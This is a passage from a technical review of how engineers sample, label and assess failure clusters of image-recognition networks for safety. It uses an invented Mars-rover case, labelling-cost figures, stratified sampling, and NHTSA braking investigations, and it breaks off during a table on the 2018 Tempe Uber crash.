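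The way a tool displays the images can help too. In an example from *VISLIX* (2025), a detector made an error on some barrels. A wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error. Heatmaps were popular with crowd workers in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), which collected 5,971 answers about 1,200 displays. But an aid's popularity is weak evidence that it leads to correct descriptions. The students in the 2023 study found PlaneSpot's groups easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were not significantly more accurate.

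### The chance of missing a dangerous minority

Suppose a share $q$ of the images in a large cluster show a hazardous error, and the engineers pick $k$ images at random. Each pick has a chance of $1-q$ of being harmless, so the chance that the engineers see no hazardous image is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^k$$

| Hazardous share of the cluster | Chance that 5 images miss it | Chance that 10 images miss it | Images needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
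|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

Inspecting five images is therefore enough to find an error that affects half the cluster, but will usually miss one that affects a tenth of it. If all five images are harmless, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that less than about 45 per cent of the cluster is hazardous, because setting $(1-q)^5$ to 0.05 gives a $q$ of 0.45.

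The figures for small clusters differ slightly because each image the engineers inspect leaves fewer to choose from. In the invented rover case, suppose 3 of the 32 images in a cluster show a hazardous error. The chance that a sample of five contains none of them is

$$\frac{\binom{29}{5}}{\binom{32}{5}} = \frac{27 \times 26 \times 25}{32 \times 31 \times 30} = 0.59$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the hazardous images, the engineers would need to inspect 20 of the 32. If they inspect five and find them all harmless, up to 13 of the other 27 could still be hazardous, at the same confidence level.

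The risk of missing a hazard grows with the number of clusters that contain one. If four of the rover's 25 clusters each contain three hazardous images, the engineers have a 41 per cent chance of finding the problem in each. Their chance of missing it in at least one of the four is 1 − 0.41⁴, or 97 per cent.

The engineers can draw a much stronger conclusion from the 125 inspected images about the whole archive than about any one cluster. If all 125 are harmless, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 2.4 per cent of the archive is hazardous (19 of the 800 images). But they decide cluster by cluster, and the four clusters in the example together contain only 12 hazardous images, which is within that limit. A report that gives only the total number of inspected images can therefore make the evidence for each decision look stronger than it is.

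These calculations assume that engineers recognise every hazardous error they see. If they recognise only 80 per cent of them, the chance of missing a 10 per cent minority with five images rises from 59 to 66 per cent. An ORBIT archive also contains images that are not failures. If one of the five is correctly labelled and the other four are harmless errors, the engineers can rule out only a hazardous share above about 53 per cent of the cluster's failures.

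Standard sample-size formulas are meant for estimating how common something is, so they don't solve this problem. *Cochran's formula*, for example, gives the sample needed to estimate a percentage within a chosen margin of error. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) used it to decide how many of 7,899 robot failures two experts should explain. The result was 192, which gives a margin of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to describe the common types of failure, but a purely random sample of 192 would have a 38 per cent chance of missing a type that accounted for 40 of the 7,899.

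### Choosing which images to inspect

The formulas above apply only to random samples, so engineers should have a program pick the images at random and record the seed so that an auditor can reproduce the sample. If they instead pick five images that look typical, they can't calculate what they may have missed.

Central images are useful for naming a scenario. *Zetta ζ* (2026), a system for improving robots, groups failed runs and uses the *medoid* of each group, the run closest to its centre, as the main case for diagnosis. This saves work if all the failures in a group have the same cause. The fault counts by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues depend on a similar assumption. But central images are poor for finding hazards, because an unusual image is likely to be far from the centre.

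Engineers can cover more of a cluster by picking images that differ from each other. A simple way is to start with the medoid and repeatedly add the image that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. For a cluster of heads turning from straight ahead to sideways, this would include both ends of the range. This method will not reliably find a dangerous error in an image that looks like the rest of the cluster, such as a small rock that the DNN has missed on shadowed ground.

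For images from ORBIT, engineers can also start with those on which the DNN seems least reliable. The program has already computed a score for each image, such as the overlap between the label maps for the original and the mirrored copy. A low overlap suggests a large error, but the error may only affect the boundary between soil and sand. The score also misses errors that the DNN makes on both copies.

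Selecting images by the likely type of error suits a hazard analysis better. The engineers can list the images in which one label map shows rock where the other shows sand, and inspect several. In an example cluster of 32 images, 8 have this disagreement and 3 of the 32 are hazardous. The engineers inspect 3 of the 8 and 2 of the other 24. The table gives their chance of seeing no hazardous image.

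| Selection of five images | All 3 hazardous images are disputed | None of the 3 is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59% | 59% |
| Three disputed, two others | 18% | 76% |

Targeted selection helps a lot if the signal is informative, but it does harm if the dangerous errors are consistent. To guard against this, the engineers can draw five images at random before adding targeted ones. They should record the two sets separately, because only the random set supports conclusions about the whole cluster.

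They can also look at every image without labelling them all. SAFE's software puts each cluster in its own folder and creates an animation of all its images. The rover team could see all 800 images by watching 25 animations, ideally with the DNN's labels drawn over them. This may reveal an image that does not belong in its cluster or a large rock marked as sand. Small rocks in shadow are easy to miss in an animation, so watching the animations can only supplement careful inspection of the sample.

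### Describing a cluster by simulator settings

SEDE, a method from the Luxembourg group and IEE, replaces an engineer's impression of a cluster with explicit conditions, such as a head turned by more than a certain angle. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) apply it to failures on real photographs. They first use HUDD to cluster the failing photographs, and then run four steps for each cluster:

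1. A genetic algorithm varies the simulator's settings to generate images whose heatmaps place them in the cluster, while keeping the images as different from each other as possible.
2. Another search generates similar images on which the DNN fails.
3. For each of those, a further search looks for a close match that the DNN gets right.
4. PART, a rule-learning algorithm, finds conditions on the settings that separate the failing images from the correct ones.

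PART ignores any setting that has similar values in both groups. If all the heads look upwards, for example, its rules will not include that. SEDE therefore takes each setting the rules don't use and adds its range among the failing images. In an example from the paper, the result includes heads that look up by more than 10 degrees and turn sideways by more than about 50 degrees.

Comparing failing images with similar correct ones addresses the problem Johnson and colleagues found, because it can distinguish a cause of failure from a coincidence. Fahmy and colleagues tested each cluster's conditions by generating 500 new images that matched them and measuring the DNN's accuracy on those images.

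| DNN | Accuracy on random simulator images | Accuracy on images that meet the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Face landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 clusters tested. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, but the size of the drop also matters. The DNN's accuracy on images that meet a cluster's conditions ranges from almost zero to about 80%. Where it is near 80%, the conditions must leave out much of what causes the failures.

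SEDE produced no conditions for another five clusters. For four of them, the search could not generate any image that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found no images on which the DNN failed, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. The searches also take 80 to 400 hours of computing on average, depending on the simulator.

A rover team would face a similar limitation. The Mars simulator that Attaoui and Pastore used takes only the rover's position and orientation as input, so SEDE could describe a failure in those terms but not by the length of a shadow. SEDE also needs to know which simulated images the DNN gets right. For head pose, the simulator settings provide the correct answer, but ORBIT is meant for simulators that don't provide label maps.

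### Extracting rules from the DNN

Engineers who suspect a cause can look for other images that show it with *feature-guided analysis*, if they have access to the DNN's neurons. People first mark which images in a training set contain a feature, such as a shadow. A program then fits a decision tree that predicts the feature from the neurons' activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that the feature is present if one neuron's activation is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94.

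Two measures describe how good a rule is. *Precision* is the share of images satisfying the rule that really have the feature, and *recall* is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, report these averages from earlier tests:

| DNN or dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, for aircraft on the ground | 77% | 62% |
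| YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector | 74% | 32% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60% |

With a recall of 32 per cent, a rule for shadows would miss about two thirds of the shadowed images. Formica and colleagues therefore combine several rules for the same feature. Each rule is a path through the same decision tree, and an image can follow only one path, so the rules' recalls can be added. In their worked example, 4,000 images have the feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false alarms, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221 false alarms. Together they find all 4,000 with a precision of 94 per cent.

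In tests, combining rules raised recall by 26 per cent on handwritten digits and by 31 per cent on images of lymphoma tissue, while precision fell by less than 1 per cent. Both datasets are much simpler than landscape images in which every pixel needs a label. The method also depends on people choosing the right feature, so it can extend an engineer's description to more images but cannot reveal a cause nobody has thought of.

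### Descriptions by language models

Automatic text descriptions require neither a simulator nor access to the DNN. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. *Slice-then-tag* methods cluster the failures, then have a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. *Tag-then-slice* methods tag each image, then look for combinations of tags with many errors. Tagging first makes the meaning of each group clear from the start, but limits the method to groups that its tags can express.

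Descriptions added after clustering are sometimes useless. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) shows examples such as "kate moss photo of a person" for a group of images on which a model did badly. An engineer could not use that to identify an unsafe pose, background or kind of lighting.

Vision-language models can also explain individual failures before any clustering. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) gave these models frames from before and after a robot's failure, along with the robot's task and planned actions. The models wrote an explanation for each failure, and a language model then grouped the explanations and named each group. It set aside failures that fitted no group. Engineers should inspect these failures for the same reason they should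 inspect noise points.

The researchers compared the models' explanations with those that experts had written for 100 simulated and 30 real failures in kitchen tasks, using a language model to judge whether they matched. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' explanations for 76 per cent of the simulated failures but only 57 per cent of the real ones. Newer models probably do better, but a rover team would have to measure that on its own images, where the model would have no task plan to use.

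Auditors should also check how a team measured agreement. On the real failures, the model Cosmos-Reason1-7B had a higher text-similarity score than Gemini (0.69 against 0.63), but its explanations agreed with the experts' only 13 per cent of the time. Two sentences about a robot dropping a pot can be very similar even if they give different reasons for the drop.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of AI agents, includes a check that would also suit image clusters. A language model drafts a description of a group of failures and tests it on every failure in the group and on the most similar failures outside it. The program accepts the description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the similar ones outside. Otherwise, it leaves the group unresolved.

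Rover engineers could do the same by hand with the images they have labelled. They would test the description "small rocks in shadow" on the five images from the cluster and on the most similar labelled images from other clusters. The description should also name the error. "Small rocks in shadow that the DNN labels as sand" would not fit an image in which the DNN labels shadowed sand as rock, so the engineers would notice that the cluster contains two errors with different consequences.

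## The cost of labelling and how to spend it

Inspecting an image can take seconds or hours, depending on what engineers want to learn from it. Clustering reduces the number of images they inspect, and that part of the saving is easy to calculate. With $k$ clusters, $n$ failing images and five inspected images per cluster, engineers inspect this share of the failures:

$$\text{inspection ratio} = \frac{5k}{n}$$

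Attaoui and colleagues report the ratio for HUDD and SAFE on six DNNs. SAFE's figures are medians over ten trained copies of each DNN, except the face-landmark DNN, for which the researchers had only one copy.

| DNN | Failures (HUDD) | Clusters, HUDD | Ratio, HUDD | Clusters, SAFE | Ratio, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 25 | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 9 | 1.9% |
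| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 24 | 8.0% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 64 | 20.5% |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 26 | 26.2% |

The ratio of inspected images to failures is five divided by the average number of images per cluster, so clustering usually saves the least work when there are few failures. The gaze DNN had over ten times as many failures as the drowsiness DNN, but HUDD sorted them into only two more clusters. In the invented rover case, the ratio is 125 out of 800, or 15.6 per cent. A team with 100 failures in 12 clusters would inspect 60 of them, so it might as well inspect all 100.

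These ratios are based on the number of images, assuming five per cluster, not on measured hours. They also come from test sets with ground truth, where an engineer only has to look at each image. ORBIT's images have no ground truth, so the same ratio can mean far more work.

### What a label costs

More detailed labels take longer to make. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites averages of 4.1 seconds to assign a class to a photograph and 10.1 minutes to draw a full mask, which labels every pixel. Both figures come from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

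City streets take longer to label. According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a full mask took more than 1.5 hours on average, including quality control, while a coarse outline took under 7 minutes per image. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) reports similar times for another driving dataset, about 75 minutes for a full mask and 7 for a coarse one, based on ten images of each kind.

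In Cityscapes, 97 per cent of the pixels with a coarse label had the same class in the full mask. But annotators could leave pixels unlabelled, and someone with seven minutes per image might well leave out a small rock in shadow.

Boxes around objects take less time to draw than masks, though published estimates of that time can be too low. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) estimates that boxes and class tags take 3 minutes per Cityscapes image, assuming 7 seconds per box. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 44 seconds per box when people searched street scenes for pedestrians and drew the boxes. At that rate, the boxes and tags for a Cityscapes image would take 14 minutes.

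Difficult images can take much longer than 1.5 hours to label. For *MUSES* (2024), a set of driving scenes that includes fog, rain, snow and night, annotators spent 3 hours on an easy image and 8 hours 40 minutes on a very hard one. Quality control took almost half of that time. The images on which a DNN fails may also be hard for people, so a team should time the labelling of a few of its own failure images before it sets a budget.

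### A cheaper question for the rover team

At 1.5 hours per mask, the rover team would need 187.5 hours for its 125 inspected images and 1,200 hours for all 800. The team can check whether the DNN missed an obstacle in the rover's path without a mask. Assuming each check takes two minutes, it could check all 800 images in under 27 hours.

| What the team wants to know | Label | Time per image | 125 images | 800 images |
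|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the DNN miss an obstacle in the path? | yes or no | 2 minutes | 4.2 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Roughly which areas did it mislabel? | coarse outlines | 7 minutes | 14.6 hours | 93.3 hours |
| Exactly which pixels are wrong, and what is the mIoU? | full mask | 1.5 hours | 187.5 hours | 1,200 hours |

At an assumed 50 dollars an hour, the yes-or-no answers for all 800 images would cost about 1,300 dollars and the full masks 60,000. Checking every image also removes the risk that a sample of five misses a dangerous minority.

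The quick question, whether there is an obstacle in the rover's path, works only if the team defines it carefully. The engineers have to agree on the smallest rock that could damage the rover and on how far ahead the path extends. They should look for obstacles before they see the DNN's labels, which might otherwise influence them. The question also covers only one hazard. If the DNN labels deep sand as bedrock, the rover could get stuck even with no obstacle in its path, so the team would need a second question to cover that hazard.

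Masks are still necessary when a decision depends on the exact size of an error, and for retraining.

### Letting a model draft the labels

Masks take less time to make if a program drafts them and a person corrects the draft. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues measured the saving on 82 microscope images of steel. Three experts needed 170 hours to label the images from scratch and 37 hours to correct drafts, a reduction of 78 per cent. Each expert labelled the same images both ways, so some of the saving may come from familiarity with the images.

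The drafts were almost useless for titanium nitride, which is the rarest class, at 0.17 per cent of the pixels, and one of the two that interest materials scientists most. For this class, the drafts overlapped with the final labels by at most 0.1 per cent, so the experts had to find the titanium nitride themselves. Small rocks on Mars could pose the same problem. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues also warn that correcting a draft with many false boundaries can take longer than labelling from scratch.

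Newer tools use models to check draft labels as well as to make them. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that outlines whatever objects a user names, and reports a test on pictures of food and drink, which neither the model nor the AI checkers had trained on. The checkers doubled labelling output. Work became only 36 per cent faster when the named object was present and five times faster when it was absent, but confirming that there is no rock is the riskiest task for a rover team to leave to a model.

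People may also accept drafts too readily. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 people to mark normal and abnormal events in ambiguous videos. Drafts reduced the average time by 23 per cent and made the annotators agree more with each other. The drafts may have removed careless differences, or people may have copied the same mistakes from them. One participant in the interview study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reported that "annotators over-trusted tool outputs".

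The greatest danger is a labelling model that tends to make the same errors as the DNN under test. Suppose the DNN misses one rock in each of 40 images. If the labelling model misses 10 per cent of these rocks, four of the DNN's errors will look like correct outputs unless a person notices the rock. If the labelling model learned from the same data as the DNN and misses 80 per cent of the rocks, 32 errors will look correct.

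Object detectors used to find labelling errors can miss a large share of them, even when people check everything the detectors flag. Penquitt and colleagues used two detectors to search for missing or badly placed pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. One detector missed 21 per cent of these errors and the other missed 44 per cent. The share missed rose to as much as 66 per cent under looser criteria that included very small pedestrians.

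Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) extended this to four datasets in a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They estimate that the original labels missed 11.1 per cent of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5 per cent in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked to be ignored. The best automatic method for finding label errors found 44 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, and 28 to 57 per cent of its alarms were correct.

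A rover team can reduce the risk by drafting labels with a model trained on different data from the DNN, and never with the DNN itself. The team should also label a random sample of images from scratch and compare those labels with the corrected drafts. Any rock that appears only in the labels made from scratch is one that people missed when working from the drafts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A sensible plan is to inspect a few images in every cluster, then spend the rest of the budget where the possible harm is severe or the first images disagree. Statisticians have a related method, *stratified sampling*, which divides a collection into groups and draws a random sample from each. If the groups are clusters, the estimated share of hazardous images in the whole archive is

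$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of images in cluster $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat p_h$ is the share of inspected images in that cluster that are hazardous. Without the weights $N_h/N$, clusters that engineers inspected more heavily would count too much.

*Neyman allocation* divides a fixed number of labels so that this estimate is as precise as possible. It assigns more labels to clusters that are large or mixed:

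$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

The true share $p_h$ is unknown, so a team has to estimate it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version of Neyman allocation to tests of language models.

Using the first five images to estimate $p_h$ can be dangerous in a hazard analysis. If all five are harmless, the estimate is zero and the cluster receives no further labels, even though many of its other images could be hazardous. The team can instead estimate $p_h$ as $(x+1)/(m+2)$, where $x$ is the number of hazardous images among the $m$ inspected, so that the estimate is never zero. They can also multiply each cluster's share of the budget by a weight for the severity of the possible harm.

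Suppose the rover team has inspected five images in each of three clusters and can afford 30 more:

| Cluster of 32 images | Hazardous among the first five | Severity weight | Further images, standard formula | Further images, adapted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled sand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shadowed rocks | 2 | 5 | 27 | 16 |
| Rocks in glare | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

The standard formula assigns all 30 to the shadowed rocks, where only 27 images are left. Under the adapted formula, the team also returns to the rocks in glare, where an undiscovered error could be just as harmful. The weights here are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

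Stratification by itself may add little precision. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares ways of estimating a classifier's performance on handwritten digits. With 800 to 1,400 labels, plain stratified sampling was 0.98 to 1.03 times as efficient as random sampling, and an adaptive version was 1.03 to 1.16 times as efficient. A method that chose each image with a probability based on its score was 11 times as efficient at 600 labels.

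The gain from stratification depends on how much the clusters differ in their share of hazardous failures. If 80 per cent of the failures were hazardous in 2 of the rover's 25 clusters and 5 per cent in the others, drawing the same number from each cluster would be about 1.7 times as efficient as random sampling. If the share were the same in every cluster, there would be no gain.

Estimating a failure rate is a different task from finding failures. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, evaluates sampling methods on each task separately. If a rover team favours suspicious images but also wants to estimate how common errors are, it has to correct for those images' higher chance of being sampled.

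*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reports that simple random sampling gives the right answer on average, but that its estimates usually vary a lot from sample to sample. A small random sample is therefore useful as a check, but unlikely to give a precise rate.

### How many opinions to seek

Even experts disagree about difficult images. In the steel study, titanium nitride often blended into the material around it, and the experts met to agree on labels for doubtful regions.

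Penquitt and colleagues measured the value of extra opinions in their 2025 study. They asked crowd workers whether a box in a street scene contained a pedestrian and estimated the share of people who would say yes. More answers narrowed the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share:

| Answers per box | Average width of the interval | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.41 | 38 seconds |
| 22 | 0.29 | 57 seconds |
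| 33 on average | 0.26 | 78 seconds |

The researchers got the 22 answers by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. They then sought more answers only where people disagreed, which raised the average to 33. The cheapest option introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers concluded that low-quality checks add more errors than they remove.

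The rover team doesn't have time to collect many opinions on every image. At two minutes each, 11 answers for all 800 images would take 293 hours. If only 60 images could change a verdict, 11 answers for each would take 22 hours. The team might start with two engineers who answer independently, then add more engineers where the first two disagree or where the possible harm is severe.

A majority vote is a poor way to combine engineers' labels for rocks that are easy to overlook. Suppose each engineer independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a small rock in shadow. One engineer misses it 40 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three still misses it 35 per cent of the time. If the team follows up whenever at least one of the three reports a rock, it misses the rock only 6 per cent of the time. This produces more false alarms, but the engineers can resolve them by looking at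 the image together.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that suggesting a class in the interface raised its share of the answers by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect in KITTI. It is therefore safer to ask "What is this dark patch?" than "Is this a rock?"

AI4MARS, the public set of labelled Mars images, uses stricter rules for agreement. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications* (2025), ten people labelled each image. A training pixel kept its label only if at least three people labelled it and two thirds of them agreed. For the test set, experts had to agree completely. These rules make the remaining labels more reliable, but they exclude the pixels that people find hardest, and the DNN may fail on those same pixels.

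The test set has another weakness for a team worried about collisions, because large rocks appear in only two of its 322 images (Goh, Chen and Wilson, 2022, *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels*). A DNN could miss every large rock and still do well on the other 320. The test set that Attaoui and Pastore used has 966 images, exactly three times as many, so an auditor should check whether it repeats any images. *nnMNet* (2026) mentions inconsistent labelling standards and manual errors in other Martian datasets.

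Sometimes asking more annotators can't settle what an image shows. The *MUSES* annotators could consult video and laser measurements in a second round, and they could interpret some pixels only with that extra information. For a picture from ORBIT, engineers can look at the simulator's original image or move the simulated camera closer to see whether a dark patch is a rock. But the GAN may have changed the scene, so the original doesn't always match what the DNN received.

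## From the type of error to its physical consequence

Engineers learn from a labelled sample what the DNN got wrong in each image. To judge whether an error matters, they have to work out what the vehicle would do with the wrong output.

An error passes through several stages before it can do harm. Software combines the DNN's outputs over time and plans a path from them, the vehicle moves, and the surroundings determine whether the movement causes damage. If the rover's DNN labels a shadowed rock as sand, the error can become harmless at any of these stages. The next few images may correct it, the planned path may lead past the rock, or the rock may be low enough to drive over.

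### How an error vanishes or grows

The physical consequences of a DNN's errors can depend heavily on the software that receives its output. Suppose a car should sound an alarm when its driver has looked away from the road for two seconds. Its DNN classifies ten images a second and gets 90 per cent of them right, with errors that occur at random. In one version of the software, a single output of "looking ahead" restarts the timer, so the alarm needs 20 correct outputs in a row. It then stays silent during 54 per cent of five-second glances away from the road. In another version, the alarm needs only 15 of the last 20 outputs to be correct, and it sounds for 99 per cent of two-second glances.

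The tolerant version doesn't help if the errors persist. If the driver turns so far that the DNN misreads every image, the alarm stays silent in both versions. Failure scenarios therefore deserve more attention than scattered errors, because if the DNN is wrong in one image, it will probably be wrong in the next.

An ORBIT archive doesn't show how long an error would last, because its images are deliberately dissimilar. The rover team could instead move the simulated camera towards a rock in small steps and count the images until the DNN labels the rock correctly.

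How long an error can safely last depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. A Mars rover travels a few centimetres a second, so it takes most of a minute to reach a rock two metres away. A car at 40 km/h covers 5.6 metres in half a second. An error of that length may not matter on an empty road, but sometimes even half a second is too long. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in California, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's description doesn't indicate a perception error, but there would have been very little time to correct one.

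### Kinds of error and where they lead

Engineers can list possible errors systematically with *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. For each thing the system should do, a team uses guide words such as "no", "more", "other than" and "late" to think of ways it could go wrong.

In 2015 Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP. They applied guide words to everything that affects an image, from the light source to the camera and the algorithm, and published a checklist of more than 900 entries. They call these entries hazards, but most are conditions that make an image hard to interpret, such as glare, and are closer to what this line of research calls failure scenarios. The WildDash dataset, a 2018 successor, marks which of these conditions are present in each road scene so that engineers can measure how much each one lowers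 a DNN's performance.

A rover team could use the checklist to look for scenarios missing from its clusters. To trace consequences, the team can apply the guide words to the DNN's output instead. The table shows this for three systems.

| Kind of error | Mars rover | Driver and cabin monitoring | Road vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object ("no") | hits a rock | no alarm for a child left in the car | hits a pedestrian |
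| Phantom object ("as well as") | makes a detour, or stops if the way seems blocked | false alarm for a bag in a child seat | brakes for nothing, and another vehicle may hit it from behind |
| Wrong class ("other than") | takes deep sand for bedrock and gets stuck | takes a downward gaze for a forward one and gives no warning | expects an object to move in the wrong direction |
| Wrong position or size ("more", "less") | passes too close to a rock | warns too early or too late | brakes too late, or swerves needlessly |
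| Late output ("late") | waits, or drives on old information | warns late | has less distance left to stop |
| Flickering output | keeps changing its path | restarts the timer and gives no warning | loses track of how an object is moving |

The detour example comes from Attaoui and Pastore, and the child seat and misread gaze examples come from Attaoui and colleagues. Most of the other entries are plausible inferences that a team would have to check against its own vehicle. Flickering has its own row because an engineer cannot see it in single images.

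The same DNN can make both harmless and dangerous errors. A cabin monitor that mistakes a child for a bag could fail to warn the owner about a child left in a hot car, while one that mistakes a bag for a child raises a false alarm. False alarms may also become dangerous if they are so frequent that owners start to ignore them.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center argue in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that missing a pedestrian is generally worse than detecting one who isn't there, for two reasons. First, a car that misses a pedestrian hits an unprotected person, while a car that brakes for nothing may get hit from behind, where bodywork protects the people inside. Second, another sensor can check a detection, but if the DNN detects nothing, nothing prompts a check.

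Kees and colleagues consider missed pedestrians negligible for safety in cars whose driver must supervise at all times, because the driver has to be able to brake. That is only true if the driver is watching the road, which a gaze DNN is supposed to verify. If the gaze DNN and the pedestrian detector both fail in the dark, for example, the driver may not brake for the missed pedestrian.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, also use the ISO 26262 method to trace DNN errors to hazards. They link unfamiliar conditions to missed objects and collisions, slow output to late braking, and false obstacles to incorrect manoeuvres. They rate false obstacles as easier to control because a driver may be able to take over. But their analysis also covers cars without a human fallback, as they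 note when discussing deliberate attacks on the DNN, and nobody can take over when such a car brakes for a false obstacle either.

### Are phantom objects harmless?

NHTSA's investigations of unexpected braking show that clusters of phantom objects are sometimes acceptable for cars, but not always, even though the vehicle is only avoiding something that isn't there.

The most reassuring case concerns 695,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers complained that the cars slowed down on open roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and the investigators found no collisions. They closed the case in June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing it did not rule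 out a safety defect.

Daimler trucks had worse outcomes. The company told investigators that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. But NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) records 24 crash reports, one involving a fatality. An accurate description of the typical false activation can therefore leave out the cases that matter most for safety.

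Honda's emergency braking led to several investigations. NHTSA upgraded one, on the CR-V and Accord, to a more detailed analysis after 1,294 consumer complaints. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another, on the Insight and Passport.

| Vehicles | Reports | With a crash | With an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 13 |
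| Honda CR-V and Accord | at least 1,294 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 3 |
| Zoox robotaxis | 4 | 4 | 3 |

These figures are good evidence that needless braking can injure people, but they aren't crash rates and don't reliably show how often this happens. Most of the reports are allegations, people are more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown, and the Tesla total includes many records from the manufacturer.

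The evidence about Zoox is stronger, because the investigators concluded that the cars had contributed to the four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). The fleet had only 258 vehicles. If the person behind is on a motorcycle, no bodywork protects them in a rear-end collision.

Needless braking can start in the planning software even if the DNN's output is correct. The Zoox cars could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, as NHTSA (2025) wrote in acknowledging the recall. The motorcyclist and the cyclist were real, but the software wrongly predicted a collision.

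A simple calculation shows why the depth of the braking matters. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but reacts $r$ seconds later, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

$$\text{gap lost} = \text{speed lost by the vehicle in front} \times r$$

Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 mph, one second or 31 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front slows by 20 mph, the gap shrinks by 13 metres and the cars don't collide. If it brakes to a standstill, the driver behind would need a gap of 47 metres to avoid hitting it, so they collide. Whether a phantom object is harmless therefore depends on how hard and how long the vehicle brakes in response, and on who is following the vehicle.

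A Mars rover has no traffic behind it, so phantom rocks are probably harmless more often than phantom cars. But the "slight path deviation" that Attaoui and Pastore describe is possible only if there is a safe way round. If the DNN detects phantom rocks all over a field of rippled sand, the rover may stop or take a detour across softer ground. The rover team should check the terrain on either side of a phantom rock before calling the error harmless.

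### How changing classifications contributed to a death in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed. The car, which had lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar and cameras, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

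| Seconds before impact | Classification | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along that lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
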